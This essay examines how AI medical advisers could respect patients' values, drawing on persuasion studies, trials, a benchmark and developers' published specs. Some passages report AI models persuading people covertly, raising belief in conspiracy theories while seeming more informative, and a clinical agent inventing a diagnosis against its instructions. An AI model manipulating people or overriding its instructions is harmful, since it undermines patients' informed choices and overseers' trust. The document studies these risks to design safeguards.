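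*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed one of 60 British political issues with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. A label had little effect, but disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive on all 60 issues. Some of its influence had therefore depended on people not knowing its intent. The people who knew may also have discounted some good arguments, so the drop does not measure how much of the influence was illegitimate.

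Disclosure can also increase an adviser's influence. University of Utah Health (2016) describes a study in which men choosing a treatment for prostate cancer trusted surgeons more after the surgeons admitted a bias towards surgery. A patient who takes the admission as a sign of honesty may discount the advice less than they should. An AI that announced its default values might gain trust in the same way.

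### Reversibility

Influence is less worrying if the person can recover from it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had language models argue for or against conspiracy theories with nearly 4,000 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people rated the misleading AI as more informative than the one that argued against the theories. A later correction reversed the false beliefs, but someone has to supply it, and people who think they have been well informed have no reason to look for one.

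Opinions also drift back by themselves. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

The fading of an AI's influence would be good for voters, who get another election, but it is bad for some patients. Suppose an AI persuades someone to have their larynx removed, and six months later their values have returned to what they were before the conversation. The operation is permanent, so they now live with a choice that fits values they held for a few weeks. For such decisions, the adviser needs to find out before treatment whether the new preference lasts. Waiting a week would help if the disease allowed it, though the evidence on politics suggests that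 a week may be too short. Fading does not prove that the influence was improper, because people forget good arguments too.

### Endorsement after hearing the other side

The most direct test is whether the patient still endorses the new value after hearing the best case against it. With a human adviser, the patient often supplies some of that case by objecting, but people seem to object less to an AI. In experiments described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some people that they were talking to another person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change its mind.

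The same attitude can make people more willing to listen. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that people were more open to opposing views, and more willing to look for further counterarguments, when they thought the message came from an AI. Patients might therefore be open to an AI's case against its own advice. But the AI would have to argue both cases equally well, and a patient could not easily tell if it had deliberately weakened one.

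Developers could check this by having the AI argue for radiation with half of a large group of similar patients and for surgery with the other half, in imaginary decisions. Everyone would then hear the opposing case before choosing. The adviser's influence is

share choosing radiation when the AI argues for it − share choosing radiation when the AI argues for surgery

If the shares were 65% and 55%, the side the AI took would change the share by only 10 percentage points, and most patients would probably be choosing for reasons of their own. If they were 90% and 10%, the AI could get most patients to choose whichever option it argued for. Patients in both halves might sincerely endorse their choice, but that would be poor evidence of what they valued.

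## How an AI adviser could share a decision

An adviser that could persuade most patients to choose either treatment needs rules about how it talks to them. Shared decision-making provides many of these rules, because its advocates wanted to stop doctors from making patients' decisions while seeming only to inform them. An AI adviser needs a few more, because it may have read a patient's messages and may give the same advice to everyone who states no preference.

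### A procedure in seven steps

An AI adviser could handle a preference-sensitive decision in this order:

1. Say that there is a choice between medically reasonable options.
2. Describe the options with absolute risks, such as how many people in 100 live and die after each.
3. Ask what matters to the patient.
4. Show the patient any values inferred from other sources, and ask for corrections.
5. Recommend an option, based on the values the patient has confirmed.
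6. State what change in those values would reverse the recommendation.
7. Leave the decision with the patient.

The first three steps resemble the conversations that Elwyn and colleagues designed for doctors. The adviser should give absolute risks because relative ones can mislead. In the larynx example, 60 in 100 patients survive with surgery and 40 in 100 with radiation, so surgery gives them a 50% better chance of survival. The relative figure would be the same if 6 in 1,000 survived with surgery and 4 in 1,000 with radiation.

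The adviser should ask the patient what matters to them before showing what it has inferred about their values, because a frightened patient may agree with any plausible description. In the Singapore care-planning study, some participants changed their minds and agreed with the agent after reading its reasons. The adviser should also show the evidence for each inference, such as a dated message, so that the patient can correct mistakes, for example by explaining that the message was a joke.

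For the fifth and sixth steps, the adviser doesn't need the patient's exact utility, only which side of the threshold it is on. In the larynx example, the threshold for surgery is about 0.67, so one time trade-off question is enough:

> Would you rather live 15 years with an artificial voice, or 10 years with your own?

Ten years is 0.67 of 15, so a patient who prefers the 10 years is below the threshold and should have radiation. If new evidence lowered survival after surgery to 55%, the adviser would offer 11 years instead of 10. The adviser could then pose the same choice as a gamble on a treatment that restores the voice of two people in three and kills the other. If the patient's two answers point to different treatments, the adviser should say that the decision is close.

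A doctor could take part throughout. *AI-Supported Shared Decision-Making (AI-SDM)* (As'ad, Faran and Joharji, 2025) proposes a system that predicts a patient's risks, retrieves the relevant guidelines and turns both into a plain explanation for doctor and patient to discuss. The paper illustrates the system with a hypothetical stroke case and has no trial results. If a patient worries about having an operation, the system would rearrange the comparison of treatments to emphasise the alternatives to surgery. This is risky because it could strengthen a fear that the patient might have lost after hearing the facts.

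### A sample conversation

Suppose the larynx patient has let the adviser read some old messages. The adviser begins: "You have two reasonable treatments, and which is better for you depends partly on how you feel about losing your natural voice. Of 100 people like you who have surgery, about 60 survive and 40 die, and the survivors need an artificial voice. Of 100 who have radiation, about 40 survive and 60 die. The survivors keep their voice, though some have a sore throat or trouble swallowing for a long time. What matters most to you?"

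The patient has two children at school and wants to be there for them as long as possible. The adviser asks the patient to choose between the 15 years and the 10, and the patient chooses the 15.

The adviser brings up the messages only after this. "Last March you told a friend that losing your voice would be unbearable, and you once turned down a promotion to keep singing in a choir. I'd have guessed you would take the 10 years. Did I misread you, or has something changed?" The patient replies that this was before the diagnosis and the choir seems less important now.

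"Then I'd recommend surgery," the adviser says, "because you'd rather have more time with your children than keep your voice. I'd recommend radiation if you would give up more than about a third of your remaining years to keep your voice. Some parents would, because they want to go on reading to their children in their own voice. It's your decision, and before you make it, you could meet someone who has had the operation."

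The adviser used its guess to ask a better question, then based the recommendation on the patient's answer. It also gave a reason to choose the treatment it did not recommend, based on something the patient cared about.

### Whether people want this kind of advice

People may welcome a case for the other option if it appeals to their own values. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a standard questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas. In one, the participant had to choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. For someone who put caring for others above achievement, they would say:

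| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason | How often people chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the reasons only | Stay home and prepare | Caring for a friend includes not overextending yourself | 40% |
| Shares the decision and the reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows you care | 31% |
| Shares the decision only | Go to the party | It will strengthen your reputation | 29% |

Participants said which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. Their preference for the first was real but modest, since each adviser would have received about 33% of the choices if participants had chosen at random. Park and colleagues suggest that people may ask for advice partly to hear alternatives.

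Another possible explanation is that some people chose the adviser that agreed with them on everything. The researchers inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire and did not ask what the person would do, so someone who values friendship may still have wanted to stay home. A repeat of the experiment should ask people for their own decision first.

Participants were more reluctant to let an adviser act for them than to consult one. In a later part of the study, they could refuse all three advisers. They did so in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% about who should draft a message and 38% about who should act for them. The comparison between consulting and acting is the most reliable because both used the same six tasks, such as apologising to someone or screening job candidates. People with stronger values were more likely to refuse all three advisers for consulting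 and drafting. Participants' preference for the adviser that shared only their reasons also disappeared in this part of the study.

These choices were all hypothetical, and none was medical. They still support leaving the decision with the patient, because many people who would ask an AI for advice would not let it act for them, even when it shared their values.

### Trials with patients

No trial has tested all seven steps, but two recent studies tested parts of them. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a structured conversation helps people prepare to see a doctor. The researchers work at Google, whose parent company paid for the trial. They randomly assigned adults in the United States to an ordinary chatbot or to a visit-preparation agent running on the same language model. The agent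 had instructions to gather some background, explain what to expect, answer health questions, suggest questions for the doctor (including about alternatives) and write a summary.

The analysis covered 802 people and 866 conversations. In surveys after 460 of these conversations, 73.8% of agent users felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of those who used the ordinary chatbot. Agent users were also more likely to feel confident about what to ask (81.4% compared with 67.1%). Doctors who did not know which system had produced each conversation rated the agent's conversations as more comprehensive, and their safety ratings did not differ significantly between the two systems.

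Both groups used the same model, so the improvement came from the instructions. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to turn shared decision-making into a procedure. But the part of the task closest to shared decision-making was suggesting questions and topics for the visit. The agent's suggestions were no more comprehensive than the ordinary chatbot's, though they fit the patient's situation better.

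The trial provides little evidence about what happened at the doctor's. Only 59 of the people who answered a follow-up survey two weeks later had seen a doctor, and about 70% in each group had raised the topics they prepared. Patients' ratings of a conversation also did not correlate significantly with doctors' ratings of it, so a patient who feels well prepared may have missed something important.

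The other study tested whether an AI can ask seriously ill people what matters to them. Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations*, brought a talking AI agent on a tablet to 55 patients in an emergency department. Their average age was 74. The agent had five questions:

- What does a good day look like for you?
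- What is your understanding of your medical problems?
- Thinking about medical care in the future, what matters most to you?
- Have you talked to your family or friends about the care you'd accept if your illness got worse?
- If time becomes short, what would be most important to you then?

Forty-nine patients finished the conversation, which lasted 4.5 minutes on average. Patients gave the agent 4.25 out of 5 for how well it had heard and understood them, and gave their doctors 4.49. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study of 55 people could easily miss a real difference.

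The agent also made a few serious mistakes. It gave one patient a made-up diagnosis, despite instructions not to diagnose anyone, and twice got stuck repeating a question. The researchers traced these faults to a memory problem and saw no more after fixing it. When some patients became tearful, the agent told them "I completely understand", which doctors learn not to say to the seriously ill.

Rahman and colleagues had no comparison group and did not test whether the answers affected anyone's treatment. The questions are a good way to begin, but a doctor deciding whether to put someone on a ventilator needs to know how the patient feels about a particular trade-off. If a patient says that a good day means gardening, the adviser would still have to ask whether they would accept two weeks on a ventilator to get back to the garden, or refuse because they doubt they would ever garden again.

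A proper trial of the seven steps would recruit patients who face a real decision and give each of them a leaflet, an ordinary chatbot or the same chatbot following the steps. Researchers should measure what patients know separately from how well their choices match their values, and ask about those values again a week later. They could also give half the patients whose chatbot follows the steps a version with opposite default values. If the steps work, changing the defaults should barely affect which treatment patients choose.

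### How a benchmark scores respect for preferences

Developers improve what they measure, and patients' values are a small part of that. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) tests AI agents that can book appointments, request prescriptions and message doctors. Each of ten models had 1,200 conversations with a simulated patient. Two of the ten, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored all the conversations from 1 to 5 on six scales.

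Preferences and shared decision-making together form one of the eight parts of a scale called Clinical Helpfulness, which has a weight of 1.4 out of 8.3, or about 17% of the overall score. If the eight parts counted equally, this part would account for about 2% of the overall score. The real figure is uncertain because the scorers give one mark for the whole scale.

The benchmark gives an agent the lowest score for workflow accuracy if it books a video appointment for a patient who has said "I don't want telehealth." An agent that changes an agreed appointment time without asking can get at most 2. To score 4 on helpfulness, an agent must explain why a preferred option is unavailable and let the patient choose among the alternatives.

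These rules protect patients from having their wishes ignored, but most concern the choice of doctor or the time and type of appointment. The criteria include giving patients enough context to make an informed choice in complex decisions, but they do not test whether an agent's advice changes when the patient's values do. The helpfulness test is also so easy that it does not separate good agents from mediocre ones. Each model passed it in 89% to 100% of conversations, compared with 32% to 88% for judging how urgently a patient needed care.

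Vatanparvar and colleagues could add pairs of simulated patients with the same illness and opposite values. For example, one patient with laryngeal cancer would prefer to live 15 years with an artificial voice, and the other would prefer 10 years with their own. An agent would pass only if it recommended surgery to the first and radiation to the second, and told each what would change the recommendation. Scorers could also have the patient correct a value the agent had inferred, halfway through the conversation, and check that the agent stopped using it.

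### Developers' rules on autonomy

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is the final authority on the character and values the company intends for Claude. An unofficial *Glossary* of the constitution's terms defines autonomy as "respecting people's right to make their own informed decisions" about matters in their own lives.

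OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values, one of which is human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover.

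Both companies would leave the larynx decision with the patient, but OpenAI's wording would require more of an adviser. An adviser could respect the patient's right to decide by giving accurate survival figures and accepting the answer, as the Emanuels' informative doctor would. To strengthen the patient's ability to decide, it would also have to check that the patient understood the figures and help them work out how much keeping their voice mattered to them. In practice the difference may be small, because a patient who has misunderstood the figures is not making an informed decision.

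The decision is harder when what a patient says conflicts with what a model has inferred. The new Model Spec has a section on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of people's preferences. Its first value, faithfulness to human intent, suggests that the patient's own answer should take priority, but a worked example would make this clearer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An example in which a patient says 0.8 and the model has inferred 0.6 would be better.

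Published rules also don't guarantee how a model will behave. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, so outsiders still need to test what the models do.

### Licences and lawsuits

Even an adviser that followed all seven steps would lack much of what protects a doctor's patients. Doctors need a licence, which a regulator can suspend. It belongs to one person, whose skill changes slowly, whereas a company can replace a model overnight. Regulators could license each version of a model for particular kinds of decisions and require the developer to repeat a set of tests after every update.

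Developers would object that licensing delays better models, and a patient who gets worse advice in the meantime is harmed too. Automated tests would shorten the delay. PatientAgentBench generates new cases on demand, so a regulator could test each version of a model in a thousand conversations without giving developers the answers in advance.

Patients can also sue doctors, and the modern duty to disclose risks exists largely because people like Jerry Canterbury sued. Someone harmed by an AI's advice may not know whether to blame the developer, the hospital that offered the system or the doctor who relied on it. Legislators could make the company that offers the adviser liable when it fails to mention a material risk, and require the company to carry insurance, as doctors commonly do.

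Liability might make AI advisers give patients too many warnings, just as it led hospitals to use consent forms. The seven steps could help because they leave a record of what the patient said mattered. Courts use the reasonable-person test partly because they distrust what injured patients say afterwards. A record made before treatment would let a court consider what this particular patient wanted to know. If the larynx patient had told the adviser how much they enjoyed eating with their family, and the adviser never mentioned that radiation can make swallowing difficult, the omission would be hard to defend. The patient should receive a copy of the record and control who else can read it.

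### Whose interests the adviser serves

Doctors have a duty to put their patients first. Some instead recommend the operation they like performing, but a patient can then complain that the doctor broke a rule. An AI adviser, however, takes instructions from several parties. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. A health insurer that built an application could therefore limit what the adviser did for the patient.

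Anthropic has a similar problem. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the law professor Yuval Shany argues that Claude's constitution avoids the question of what happens if Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic conflicts with its commitment to public trust. He also points out that Anthropic may give Claude more specific guidance on medical advice, and that the constitution does not make clear the source of that guidance.

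One remedy would be to impose a legal duty of loyalty on any company that offers personal medical advice, and to ban payments that depend on which treatment the patient chooses. Companies would probably prefer to disclose such payments, but admitting a bias can increase patients' trust, as it did for the prostate surgeons. Disclosure is better suited to instructions that cannot simply be banned, such as an insurer's rule about which treatments to discuss.

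### Second opinions and shared defaults

A patient who doubts one doctor can see another. Two health apps with different names may run on the same model, and a second opinion from the same model is worth little. Suppose each adviser fails to mention a good option 10% of the time, and r is the correlation between their failures. The chance that both fail is

0.1 × 0.1 + r × 0.1 × 0.9

If two advisers each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time. If the correlation between their failures is 0.5, both fail 5.5% of the time, and if they always fail together, the second opinion adds nothing. Apps should therefore name the model they use, and researchers should publish how often different models make the same mistakes. The second adviser should not see the first one's answer. Doctors aren't fully independent either, because they read the same guidelines,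 but a patient considering an operation that cannot be reversed should still be able to ask a human who has examined them.

The lack of variety matters even more for default values, because changing an AI's default can affect far more patients than a single doctor could by changing their mind. Suppose 2,000 people facing the larynx patient's choice tell the same AI nothing about their values and follow its advice. If its default utility for life without natural speech is 0.70, they all have surgery and 1,200 survive. If an update lowers the default to 0.65, they all have radiation and 800 survive. A change too small for anyone to notice in conversation would cause 400 more deaths, among people who never said they would accept a higher risk of death to keep their voice.

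Developers could vary the default at random to restore some variety, but then a patient's treatment would depend on luck. It would be better to have no default for a decision like this. The adviser would recommend surgery for people who would take the 15 years and radiation for those who would take the 10, and let the patient say which description fits. If a default is unavoidable, developers should publish it, and health authorities should watch for sudden changes in treatment rates after an update. One advantage of a shared default over the separate habits of thousands of doctors is that the developer can correct it for everyone at once.

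### People who want a plain answer

Many people who ask for advice don't want to go through a seven-step procedure. They may be exhausted, or trust the adviser, or find it upsetting to weigh keeping their voice against living longer. Many would rather leave the final decision to a doctor. A procedure that makes everyone deliberate would impose one idea of a good patient on people who reject it, and would probably suit confident, educated patients best.

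The trials suggest that the burden can be fairly small. In the study by Tan and colleagues, 42.5% of conversations with the structured agent ended before the person had finished, compared with 41.1% of those with the ordinary chatbot. A version of the agent that gave shorter replies did about as well as the standard one. The emergency patients answered their questions in less than five minutes.

The adviser can also give the answer first. It could tell the larynx patient, "I'd have the surgery, unless you'd give up more than a third of your remaining years to keep your voice." The patient then knows that there is a choice, what the adviser recommends and what would change the recommendation. The patient can stop there or ask for the survival figures. If a question doesn't depend on the patient's values, such as whether an antibiotic will cure a cold, the adviser should simply answer it.

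Patients who do not want to consider even the one condition can hand the decision over. Before an irreversible operation, the adviser should still ask them once whether there is anything they could not bear to lose. If a patient names something, such as their voice, the adviser has good reason to slow down. Otherwise, it should give a plain answer.
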